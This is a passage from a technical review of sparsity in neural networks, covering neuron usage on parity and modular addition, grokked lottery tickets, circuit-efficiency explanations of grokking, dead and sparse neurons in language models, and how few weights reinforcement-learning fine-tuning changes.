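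Theory points the same way. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks with the largest possible margin for the size of their weights. For modular addition with a squared activation, they proved that such a network has at least one neuron for every frequency, provided that it is wide enough. For the parity of three bits with a cubed activation, four neurons are enough:

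24·x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³

But Morwani and colleagues measure weight size in a way that doesn't increase the total when a neuron is split into scaled copies, so their theory sets no upper limit on the number of neurons in use.

The small number of useful patterns can't fully explain why so few neurons are used, because a thousand neurons could divide into eight groups of 125, one for each pattern. Goldt and colleagues' student networks did something similar, using several neurons to represent each of their teacher's. When Sager and colleagues equalized the gradients on parity, participation rose from 0.15 to 0.96 and accuracy stayed at 100%. So the training method determines whether the network ends up with the sparse solution that the task allows.

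Weight decay has been tested most thoroughly, though mainly on addition. Sager and colleagues' standard method adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales them together. A neuron with a small gradient then takes a full-sized step that mostly shrinks its weights. To confirm this, they adjusted only each neuron's decay, which raised participation from 0.61 to 0.99. Equalizing the gradients while keeping each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay left participation at 0.57. With AdamW, which applies the decay separately, participation was already 0.91.

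On parity, Merrill and colleagues report sparse networks at both strengths of weight decay they tried, but they don't report a run without weight decay. Pearce and colleagues saw redundant neurons under ordinary weight decay in a small demonstration that also used a parity task, so weight decay alone doesn't guarantee that redundant neurons disappear.

The optimizer mattered less than the form of weight decay. On the addition task, replacing Adam with SGD lowered participation only slightly, to 0.53.

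The hinge loss is the least tested difference. Barak and colleagues' networks learned parity with hinge, squared and cross-entropy losses, but the comparison didn't cover how many neurons they used. Sager and colleagues' standard method uses cross-entropy, so parity networks can become sparse without the hinge loss. An experiment that changed only the loss would show whether the hinge loss makes them sparser.

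Width affects participation in addition networks too. In Sager and colleagues' networks, it fell from 0.94 with 32 neurons to 0.16 with 2,048. Multiplying participation by width gives the equivalent number of equally used neurons, which rose from 30 to 332. Very wide addition networks can leave most of their capacity nearly unused, but they still use many more neurons than the parity network.

Part of the gap comes from how the neurons are counted. Sager and colleagues could cut the addition networks from 2,048 neurons to an average of 143, while keeping accuracy at 95%, by removing the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights. This is the closest match to Merrill and colleagues' procedure, although it tolerates some errors. When they chose which neurons to remove by the effect on accuracy, between 33 and 98 were left. Adding a trainable scaling factor to each neuron, with weight decay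 on that factor, reduced the number to between 14 and 22.

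## Reusing the subnetwork of a grokked network

In Merrill and colleagues' parity networks, a few neurons took over the task just as accuracy on new examples began to rise. If a grokked network relies on a small part of its weights, that part, trained alone, might learn the task without the long delay. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2025) tested this in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* by applying the lottery ticket procedure to networks that had already grokked. They call the resulting subnetworks grokked tickets.

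### Making a grokked ticket

Their main task was addition modulo 67. They used each pair of numbers in only one order, which gave 2,211 sums, and trained on 40% of them. Because no pair appears in both orders, a network can't get held-out sums right just by learning that order doesn't matter, which is how He and colleagues' network did it.

The network converts each number into a learned list of 500 values, called an embedding. It adds the two lists and passes the result to 48 ReLU neurons.

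The researchers first trained the full network until it grokked. As usual, they then removed the trained weights closest to zero (60% by default), reset the rest to their starting values, and trained this subnetwork on the same sums.

To measure the delay, Minegishi and colleagues used the ratio

τ = t_gen / t_mem

where t_mem is the step at which accuracy on the training sums passes 95%, and t_gen is the step at which accuracy on the held-out sums does. If a network memorizes by step 500 and generalizes by step 10,000, τ is 20. Making all of its learning twice as fast would leave τ unchanged, so a lower value means that generalization has sped up relative to memorization.

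The pruning again removes individual weights, so the results don't show how many neurons a grokked ticket needs. The network is also fairly narrow for its task, since giving three neurons to each of the 33 possible frequencies would take 99 neurons.

### How much the delay shrinks

With a grokked ticket, accuracy on the held-out sums rose at almost the same time as accuracy on the training sums. The ratio τ was lowest when the mask removed about 70% of the weights. Removing 30% shortened the delay less, and with 90% removed, the network failed to generalize.

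Part of the drop in τ comes from slower memorization, because t_mem rose as Minegishi and colleagues removed more weights. But t_gen also fell, so the tickets did generalize sooner.

How well a ticket generalized depended strongly on when its mask was taken. The researchers took a mask every 2,000 epochs and retrained a ticket from each. Tickets from masks taken before about epoch 25,000 never fully generalized, and their accuracy on new sums tracked that of the full network when the mask was taken. Later masks gave tickets that generalized perfectly and with less delay.

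Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer, on other modular operations, on sparse parity and on polynomial regression (learning to compute a polynomial from examples). The same happened in a four-layer network trained on MNIST under conditions that produce grokking.

### Controls for weight size and sparsity

A grokked ticket starts with less total weight and fewer connections than the full network, and either difference might shorten the delay. Minegishi and colleagues tested the two differences separately.

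To test whether the ticket generalizes sooner because its total weight is smaller, they shrank all the starting weights of one full network to match the ticket's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and those of another to match its L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). If the ticket keeps 40% of the weights and these are typical in size, matching the L2 norm means multiplying every weight by about 0.63, and matching the L1 norm means multiplying by 0.4. Both networks generalized much later than the ticket, and a transformer gave the same result.

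The size of the starting weights still affects grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that scaling up the starting weights moves modular-addition networks smoothly from steady learning to grokking. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), very small starting weights removed much of the delay, although they made training harder. The paper's explanation is that small weights must grow a lot before the network can fit its training data, and the network begins to learn useful features as they grow. The control shows only that the ticket's lower total weight isn't enough to explain its speed.

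By the end of training, the good subnetwork had an L2 norm similar to those of the other networks but a smaller L1 norm, which Minegishi and colleagues read as a sign that its weights had become stronger. Pruning itself explains some of the difference in L1 norm. If two networks have the same L2 norm and the weights within each are all equal in size, the one with 40% as many weights has an L1 norm only 63% as large.

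The untrained network was pruned to the same size as the grokked subnetwork, using SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random masks. All of these pruned networks did worse than the full network, and some of the three non-random methods did worse than random pruning. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't remove the delay in generalization.

They rejected total weight and sparsity as explanations and concluded that the ticket's "good structure" must be responsible. Because they reached this conclusion by elimination, "structure" covers everything else about the ticket, including which starting values the mask happens to keep.

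### Measuring the structure

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for signs of this structure. They compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (weights kept by both masks) / (weights kept by at least one)

Suppose two masks each keep 40 of 100 weights. If they share 30, the distance between them is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. Two unrelated masks would share about 16, for a distance of 0.75.

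The masks changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when accuracy on the held-out sums was also rising fastest. The researchers found the same pattern on parity and polynomial regression and inferred that structural changes drive generalization. But each mask is based on a ranking of the weights by size. Any large reorganization of the weights will change the ranking and can change the accuracy, so the timing doesn't show a causal link between the changes in the masks and the rise in accuracy.

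They also measured how periodic the weights were by splitting each neuron's incoming weights into waves of different frequencies and computing the entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is each frequency's share. A neuron with a single frequency scores 0, and one with equal shares of all 33 frequencies scores about 3.5. The ticket's neurons had clear periodic patterns by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. The masks were periodic too, unlike those from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or random pruning.

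Finally, they treated the network as a graph of connected points. As accuracy on new sums rose, the average path between points grew longer and then settled at a moderate length. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a point's neighbors are connected to each other, fell and then settled.

These graph measures are weaker evidence than the periodic weights. When the researchers later improved a network's accuracy by pruning alone, its average path length fell from 1.964 to 1.959 instead of rising. Its clustering coefficient fell from 0.733 to 0.719, a change far smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3.

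### Pruning a network that has memorized

The most direct experiment starts with a full network that has memorized its training sums but does not yet generalize. Minegishi and colleagues froze its weights and ran edge-popup, which learns a score for each weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They compared this to ordinary training with weight decay, and to a combination of the two methods. The table gives accuracy on held-out sums.

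| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, weights trained | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge-popup, weights frozen | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Edge-popup and weight decay, weights trained | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Choosing which weights to keep was enough to turn a memorizing network into one that got 92% of new sums right. The combined method was ahead at epoch 600, although results for ordinary training varied then by about 31 percentage points either way. By epoch 1,000, ordinary training had nearly caught up with the combined method and was well ahead of edge-popup alone.

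Edge-popup is a form of training, since it adjusts one number per weight by gradient descent on the training sums. Random networks also contain good subnetworks, so finding one inside a memorizing network doesn't mean memorizing helped produce it. Running edge-popup on the network's untrained starting weights would show whether memorizing helped. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary grokking works by selecting weights, because the weights also change during ordinary training.

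### Whether structure drives grokking

A grokked ticket's mask comes from a network that has already solved the task, so the ticket may be relearning a solution recorded in its mask. The same objection applies to large image networks, but it is especially strong here because the solution is periodic. Suppose a row of trained weights follows a cosine wave as the input number goes from 0 to 66. Pruning the 60% with the smallest magnitudes removes the weights near the wave's zero crossings and keeps those near its peaks and troughs. The mask therefore records the wave's frequency before retraining begins.

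The mask can hold more than enough such information. The embedding alone has 67 × 500 = 33,500 weights, and a mask that keeps 40% of them can hold about 32,500 bits. The right answers to all the held-out sums take only about 8,000 bits. The full network was never trained on those answers, so any information the mask contains about them comes from the rule the network learned.

The results for masks taken at different points in training fit this explanation well. A ticket generalized about as well as the network its mask came from, as we would expect if the mask contained what that network had learned. The whole procedure still includes the delay, because getting the mask requires first training the full network for about 25,000 epochs.

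Neither control tests this explanation, because the shrunken networks have no mask and the other pruning methods use masks from untrained networks. A better comparison would keep the grokked mask and draw new starting weights, as Frankle and Carbin did for image classifiers. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) makes this comparison in networks that learn a range of probable values for each weight, and also tests shuffled masks. The original tickets beat the redrawn and shuffled versions, so both the mask and the starting weights mattered in those networks.

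The starting weights may matter less in a grokked ticket. Minegishi and colleagues' weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step, so after 25,000 steps, less than one part in ten billion of a weight's starting value directly remains. The starting values can still influence the mask by affecting early training, but a weight no longer survives just because it started large. If a grokked mask worked equally well with fresh weights, most of its benefit would have to come from the solution recorded in it. If it failed, the mask might still contain the solution but assign frequencies to neurons whose new weights favor different frequencies.

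Minegishi and colleagues suggest that weight decay works as a "structure explorer", which is no longer needed once the network has found a good structure. As evidence, they trained a ticket with 81% of its weights removed and no weight decay, and it generalized fully. This shows that a suitable mask can replace weight decay, but not that tickets of other sizes can do without it, because they had searched for the highest pruning rate at which this worked. The result also fits another explanation, in which weight decay normally helps by weakening memorization and the mask has already removed the connections that memorization needs.

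### Efficiency and speed

Other explanations of grokking are based on competition between memorizing and generalizing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two circuits, or groups of weights that each carry out a computation. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger output scores from the same total weight. Once both circuits answer the training examples correctly, larger scores still reduce the loss, but weight decay penalizes larger weights, so training shifts weight to the more efficient circuit.

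According to this account, grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one right on all examples and the other only on the training examples. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. With both conditions met, the general table's contribution began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced that of the memorizing table. When they made the general table less efficient, its contribution never grew. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the network generalized without delay.

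A grokked ticket could work by changing how fast the memorizing and general circuits form. Its periodic weights appear early, and heavier pruning slows memorization, so the general circuit may no longer form much later than the memorizing one. The control for total weight doesn't rule this out, because it matches only the combined size of the starting weights, while efficiency depends on how much output each circuit gets from its share. The structural and efficiency explanations can therefore both be right.

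Varma and colleagues also found evidence that a network that has discovered a good structure doesn't always keep using it. Only memorizing takes extra weight for each example, so it is more efficient than generalizing below some critical number of examples. When they continued training grokked networks on fewer examples than this, the networks went back to memorizing and lost their accuracy on new examples, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical number, a network could end up with a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits, and one reached only 83% accuracy on new examples.

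In an ungrokking experiment, the full network can still use all its connections to memorize, but a ticket has only the connections its mask keeps. Training a grokked ticket on fewer examples than the critical number would test whether the mask prevents memorization. If the ticket kept generalizing, the mask would be doing more than helping the general circuit form sooner.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, directly measured how fast networks memorize and how fast they generalize. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They timed memorization alone by giving the networks random answers, which no rule can predict. They timed generalization by using the real task and measuring how long the networks took to reach 99% accuracy on held-out examples.

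Small networks generalized before they could have memorized a random dataset of the same size, so they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize it. As the networks grew, memorization sped up more than generalization. Consistent grokking began near the network size at which the two took equally long. Across ten moduli, this size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller.

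Memorization time depended mainly on f, the share of a network's capacity that the random answers would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11·f)

If capacity is proportional to the number of weights, keeping 40% of them raises f from 0.10 to 0.25, and memorizing takes about 5.3 times as long. This may explain why grokked tickets memorize more slowly as they get smaller.

But the random masks and the masks from the untrained network removed just as many weights without making the network generalize sooner. Slower memorization can't be the whole explanation, so a grokked mask must also make the general solution easier to learn. Measuring how long tickets take to memorize random answers would separate the two effects. Song and Ye's measurements can't fully isolate the effect on learning the general solution, because a network probably does some memorizing while it learns the real task.

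Their fitted formulas also predicted that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They still saw consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199, so the theory predicted the trend better than the exact limit.

### Nanda's lottery-ticket explanation

Even if the general circuit is more efficient, that doesn't explain why accuracy rises suddenly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) suggests that the rise is sudden because the parts of a circuit are useful only together. Its example is a pair of attention heads in a transformer that continues repeated text. The first head records at each position which word came before it, and the second uses this to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. On random sequences with one repeated stretch, neither head reduces the loss without the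 other, so nothing seems to push gradient descent to build either.

Their lottery-ticket explanation is that rough versions of the parts exist from the start. For example, a head that attends equally to all earlier words passes on a little information about the previous word. The second head can use this information, which produces a small gradient. As each head improves, the other becomes more useful and its gradient grows, so learning accelerates. Memorizing needs less coordination, so it happens first.

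They also considered whether a network might wander at random until it reaches a half-formed circuit. They thought lottery tickets were probably most of the explanation, partly because a trained circuit is too complicated to find by chance. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, they tracked how much the training loss rose when they removed one of the circuit's frequencies from the output. This increase grew smoothly for thousands of epochs before accuracy on new sums rose.

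That is good evidence against a sudden lucky discovery late in training, but it doesn't show that the circuit was there at the start. In the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda conceded that it is hard to tell a winning ticket in the starting weights from one that forms by chance in the first 200 steps. Nanda's favorite evidence came from Eric Michaud, who projected an untrained embedding onto the two main directions of the trained one and found that the numbers already lay roughly in a circle.

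Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that if a random embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some projection of it almost certainly gives a perfect circle at any chosen frequency. Finding a circle in a random embedding is therefore less surprising than it sounds. Michaud's result is stronger evidence than the existence of such a projection because the directions came from the trained network, but this also means they were known only after training.

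In their post, Nanda and Lieberum also ask why a network ends up using all its neurons if only some subnetworks are useful. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons, they found a group of three to seven neurons for every frequency. Their explanation allows for this, since rough parts can exist at many frequencies at once and training can improve all of them. A lottery among rough parts leaves neurons unused only if the winning parts suppress the rest.

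### Removing the final circuit at the start

Nanda has proposed a more direct test. Researchers would first train a network and identify the weights that form its important circuit. They would then go back to the untrained network, set those weights to zero, train it again and measure how much later it generalizes, if at all. This reverses the grokked-ticket experiment, which keeps those weights and removes the others.

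Ding and colleagues appear to have published the closest experiment. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and tracked the strength of each frequency in the embedding. Usually only a few frequencies survived training. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate.

To test for cause and effect, they changed the starting strength of one frequency and left the rest of the embedding alone. A frequency made much stronger than the others almost always survived, while one made much weaker rarely did. So the starting weights influence which solution the network learns.

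An extreme version of the experiment started with two strong frequencies and all the others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies. A weakened frequency is therefore unlikely to survive, but the network can still learn it. The experiment measured which frequencies survived but not the delay before generalization, so it answers only part of Nanda's question.

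The theory by He and colleagues predicts that another frequency would quickly become dominant. If the frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, they keep their order throughout training, so removing the dominant one leaves the next one ahead. With 11 frequencies, the smallest misalignment averages about 15 degrees and the next smallest about 30. In their equations, a frequency that starts at 30 degrees takes only about 1.5% longer to begin growing rapidly than one that starts at 15. But the equations describe a network with a squared activation, trained on the full table of sums without weight decay. A network that must first get past memorization might respond quite differently.

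Removing the circuit might also have little effect because the network has many other tickets. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) pruned image classifiers five times from the same starting weights, with different randomness in training each time. The masks overlapped barely more than chance would predict. The tickets also gave different outputs, so they weren't the same network with its neurons rearranged. Removing some of the randomness raised the overlap above chance.

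The weights in "the final circuit" can therefore differ from run to run even when the starting weights are the same. Nanda's test would be informative only if it kept the rest of training identical and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random weights. Modular addition suits this test well because the dataset is small enough to use in full at every step, which removes the randomness of SGD.

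### What a ticket preserves

If different sets of weights can lead to equally good solutions, it isn't obvious what a ticket preserves from the original network. Bebchuk and Shavit could address this in their small networks because they could directly read each neuron's detectors for groups of four inputs. Detectors with four positive weights support a yes answer, while those with one positive weight and three negative ones support a no answer. Counting how many of the four weights have the wrong sign or are too small shows how close an untrained neuron is to a finished detector.

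In one run, a mask helped before any retraining. The mask kept only the largest 25% of the trained hidden-layer weights. It lowered the trained network's accuracy from 97.8% to 72.5%, but applying it to the untrained starting weights gave 85.6%. Removing weights had been enough to create many new detectors. This is possible because an earlier layer mixes the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons, so a neuron's effective weight on each input is a sum over many of its actual weights. Removing some of those weights can change the neuron's whole pattern of effective weights.

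Retraining then brought accuracy close to the full network's, but it moved some detectors to other neurons. For example, one neuron started with a detector for a certain group that had moved to another neuron by the end of training. This left the first neuron with three detectors instead of the four it would have had.

Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of features (detectors that work well together), regardless of which neurons carry them. The mask and the starting values together put the network close to such a family, and training determines the details. So in these networks, the neurons in a winning ticket don't have fixed roles for pruning to uncover.

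Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that their account also describes what grokked tickets preserve, though they tested it on a different task. In modular addition, the features would be frequencies. Comparing the neurons of a grokked network with those of a ticket retrained using its mask would test this suggestion. If the account holds, the ticket should learn the same frequencies as the grokked network, but often on different neurons. If each neuron instead returned to its old frequency and phase, the ticket would be preserving particular neurons.

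## Language models: silent neurons and interchangeable subnetworks

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer is much like the small networks in the earlier cases, except that it has thousands of hidden neurons and nobody knows how many its task requires.

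### Neurons that never fire

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported that only a small share of the hidden neurons in trained transformers fire on any one input, and that this share is smaller in wider and deeper models. A neuron that is silent on one token may still fire on another, so the finding doesn't show that any neuron is never used.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that never fire. They ran OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron either outputs exactly zero or fires. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Essentially all of these dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons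 fired less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that this depends on how many things a layer has to represent per neuron. Early layers deal mostly with single words and short phrases, so a wide layer can give many of these their own neuron and still have some left over. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each detected only a few tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons.

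They also point out that a neuron silent on 20 million tokens might detect something even rarer. Results from a newer model make this less likely as a general explanation. *Aurora* (2026) reports that Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, has many dead neurons in its early layers but fewer than 0.1% in each layer beyond the tenth. Over 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset tested, including code, mathematics and ordinary language. The paper uses its own thresholds for "dead", so its counts aren't directly comparable with those for OPT.

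### Silence without ReLU

Most recent language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU. A common one is SiLU:

SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s))

When a neuron's weighted sum is −3, ReLU outputs 0 and SiLU outputs about −0.14. A SiLU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so we can no longer tell which neurons matter by counting zeros. Recent models also add a gate, so that each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

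In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models that had 1.5 billion weights each and differed mainly in their activation function. Each feed-forward layer had 5,632 neurons. In some runs, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the neurons' outputs.

| Version | Average neurons active per token | Loss | Average accuracy on seven tests |
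|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| ReLU with penalty, dead neurons revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |

With the penalty alone, over 30% of the neurons stayed silent for a whole training step of about a million tokens. To revive them, Cetin and colleagues shrank their gate weights slightly after each step and added random noise. This left almost no dead neurons, but the average number active per token was still 29. So a model can use only half a percent of a layer's neurons on an average token and still use nearly every neuron on some token. Pieces of web addresses activated the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most.

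Some recent models use the square of ReLU, which keeps ReLU's exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 92.7% of feed-forward outputs are zero in one such model, Nemotron-H-8B. In a smaller model, the share was about 50% at the start of training, as expected with random weights, and quickly rose to 82%. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports about 86% zeros with squared ReLU and practically none with the gated form of SiLU.

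In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied models without exact zeros and measured how many outputs they could set to zero without much harm. For each token, they kept just enough of the largest outputs to make up a chosen share of the layer's total absolute output. If five neurons output 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the share is 80%, only the first two are kept. The largest fraction they could remove while the model kept 99% of its performance was 50% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, 74% for the largest, with 27 billion, and 52% for Llama 3.1 8B.

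These fractions are averages over tokens, and a different set of neurons can be removed for each token, so they don't show that half of the neurons could be deleted permanently. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but more in the first layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, and suggests that SiLU accounts for the low counts. This may be partly a matter of definition, because a SiLU neuron can't be silent in the strict sense. SiLU may also keep neurons alive, since a neuron with a moderately negative sum still gets a gradient and can recover, while a silent ReLU neuron gets none.

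It is also unclear whether neurons drop out of language models for the same reasons as in small networks. Sager and colleagues found that in networks trained on addition, each neuron's ratio of gradient to weight decay largely determined whether it stayed in use. They tested this on a language model with 30 million weights, trained on simple stories, by equalizing the gradients while preserving the ratio. This raised the share of unused neurons to 31% instead of reproducing the standard result. They suspect that small random batches made the ratios too noisy.

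### Superposition

Unlike the addition and parity networks, a language model may need to represent more features than it has neurons, which would give it a use for every neuron. A feature is anything the model tracks, such as whether a text is in French. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent these extra features by using a combination of neurons for each feature instead of a separate neuron.

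Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each feature switches on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. A neuron in the next layer can detect the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

where n₁ and n₂ are the two neurons' outputs, each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The scheme fails if the features for neurons 1 and 2 and for neurons 3 and 4 are present together, because all four neurons are then on and all six features seem to be present. It therefore works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for many features of text.

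Each neuron here helps represent three features, so removing any one neuron loses half of the features. All four neurons are used and needed, unlike the ten identical neurons in the earlier example. A thousand neurons would form 499,500 pairs. The 512-neuron addition network has far more neurons than its solution requires, so a shortage of neurons can't be why it uses them all.

Superposition fits the concentration of dead neurons in early layers if those layers have fewer features to represent, but it is hard to confirm from neuron activity alone. Jha and Reagen (2025) measured the patterns of variation in feed-forward layers of different widths in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*. The total number of patterns, including weak ones, grew steadily with width, while the number of dominant patterns grew more slowly, so extra neurons mostly added weak patterns. Rare features would produce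 weak patterns because they seldom vary, but noise would produce them too.

### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Research on subnetworks in language models often starts with a model already trained on a large body of text. Developers then adjust the model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, or by reinforcement learning, which usually has it write its own answers and makes the better ones more likely.

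*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all parts of the network. The researchers call these weights a subnetwork, but unlike in pruning, the other weights stay in place and keep contributing to every answer, and the mask only marks which weights may change.

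To test whether the changed weights were enough, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the model before reinforcement learning, froze all the other weights and trained it again on the same data. With one method, the average test score was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% after full training. With another, it was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. The two versions also had nearly the same weights. In the first case, 94.0% agreed to within 0.00001, though this overstates the similarity because the frozen weights agree automatically.

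How many weights changed depended more on the type of data than on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, because a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. A reinforcement learning method applied to unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

Rounding explains part of the effect. These models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the weight is rounded to this format. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 for the change to show up. Reinforcement learning commonly uses steps of about 0.000003, so this would take about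 26 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights that records these small steps, so a weight that looks unchanged in bfloat16 may have moved.

Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, even under a more careful count. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) adjusts the test for a change to the size of each weight and finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, but typically only 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds this difference, and finds that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues.

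### Training a random one percent

To test whether the few weights that reinforcement learning changes are special, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose the trainable weights at random. They used three small models from the Qwen2.5 family, two with about 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. The tasks were solving mathematics problems and sorting lists of names, and a program can check the answers to both.

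1. Pick a random 1% of the weights in each part of the model and freeze the rest at their pretrained values.
2. Have the model write several answers to the same question, and score each one automatically.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the chosen weights to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.
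5. Repeat with new questions, keeping the same 1% throughout.

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, step 3 gives 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

Adewuyi and colleagues tried 20 random masks, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Any two masks shared only about 1% of their weights, as expected by chance. The researchers then trained even fewer weights, with five masks at each level. The table gives the settings for the 0.5-billion-weight models and the overall pattern of results.

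| Share of weights trained | Number of weights | Learning rate | Result compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 million | 0.000001 | |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.0001 | Equal or better with nearly all masks |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 0.001 | About equal, sometimes slightly worse |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 0.001 | About equal, sometimes slightly worse |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 0.001 | Much worse |

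The learning rates suggest that a random 1% of the weights can replace the whole because each one changes more. Suppose 100 weights each affect an output equally, and the output needs to rise by 1. Raising every weight by 0.01 would do this, as would raising a single weight by 1. Training a hundredth of the weights therefore requires changes about a hundred times as large, which matches the increase in the learning rate from full training to training 1%.

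This works only if many different weights can produce the same useful change. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior only slightly, and that only a few directions of change in the weights affect its answers much. If each direction is spread over most of the weights, a large enough random selection of weights can approximate all of these directions. They estimated about 44 such directions for one of the models. Training already did much worse with 49,000 weights, which is far more than 44, so the theory explains why random masks can work but doesn't predict how few weights are too few.

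Mukherjee and colleagues also found that when they repeated training with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the weights that change when all are free to change may not be the only ones that training could use. Rounding may also explain some of the overlap, since smaller changes survive rounding in small weights, and both runs start with the same small weights.

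A winning ticket has to learn its task without the rest of the network. In the experiments by Adewuyi and colleagues, however, the frozen 99% of the weights already hold what the model learned from text, and the random 1% only adjusts it. Their result shows that many sets of weights are interchangeable for this adjustment, but not that any of them could run the model alone.

The trainable 1% also includes weights connected to nearly every neuron. In the 0.5-billion-weight models, each feed-forward neuron has 2,688 incoming and outgoing weights, so about 27 of them remain trainable.

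The evidence so far comes from small models, narrow tasks and runs of 100 to 150 steps. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each level, and training with random masks broke down more often than full training. They also cite a 2024 study by Xu and Zhang in which random masks worked for supervised fine-tuning with only 0.001% of the weights, so the redundancy isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

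### Transformers with few connections

To find a subnetwork that performs a task by itself, researchers can set most of a language model's weights to zero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

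With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one feature over many neurons. Gao and colleagues tested whether this made its computations easier to separate, using 20 simple tasks such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss by learning a mask over the neurons and the other channels that carry information through the model. They fixed the parts the mask removed at their average activity. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

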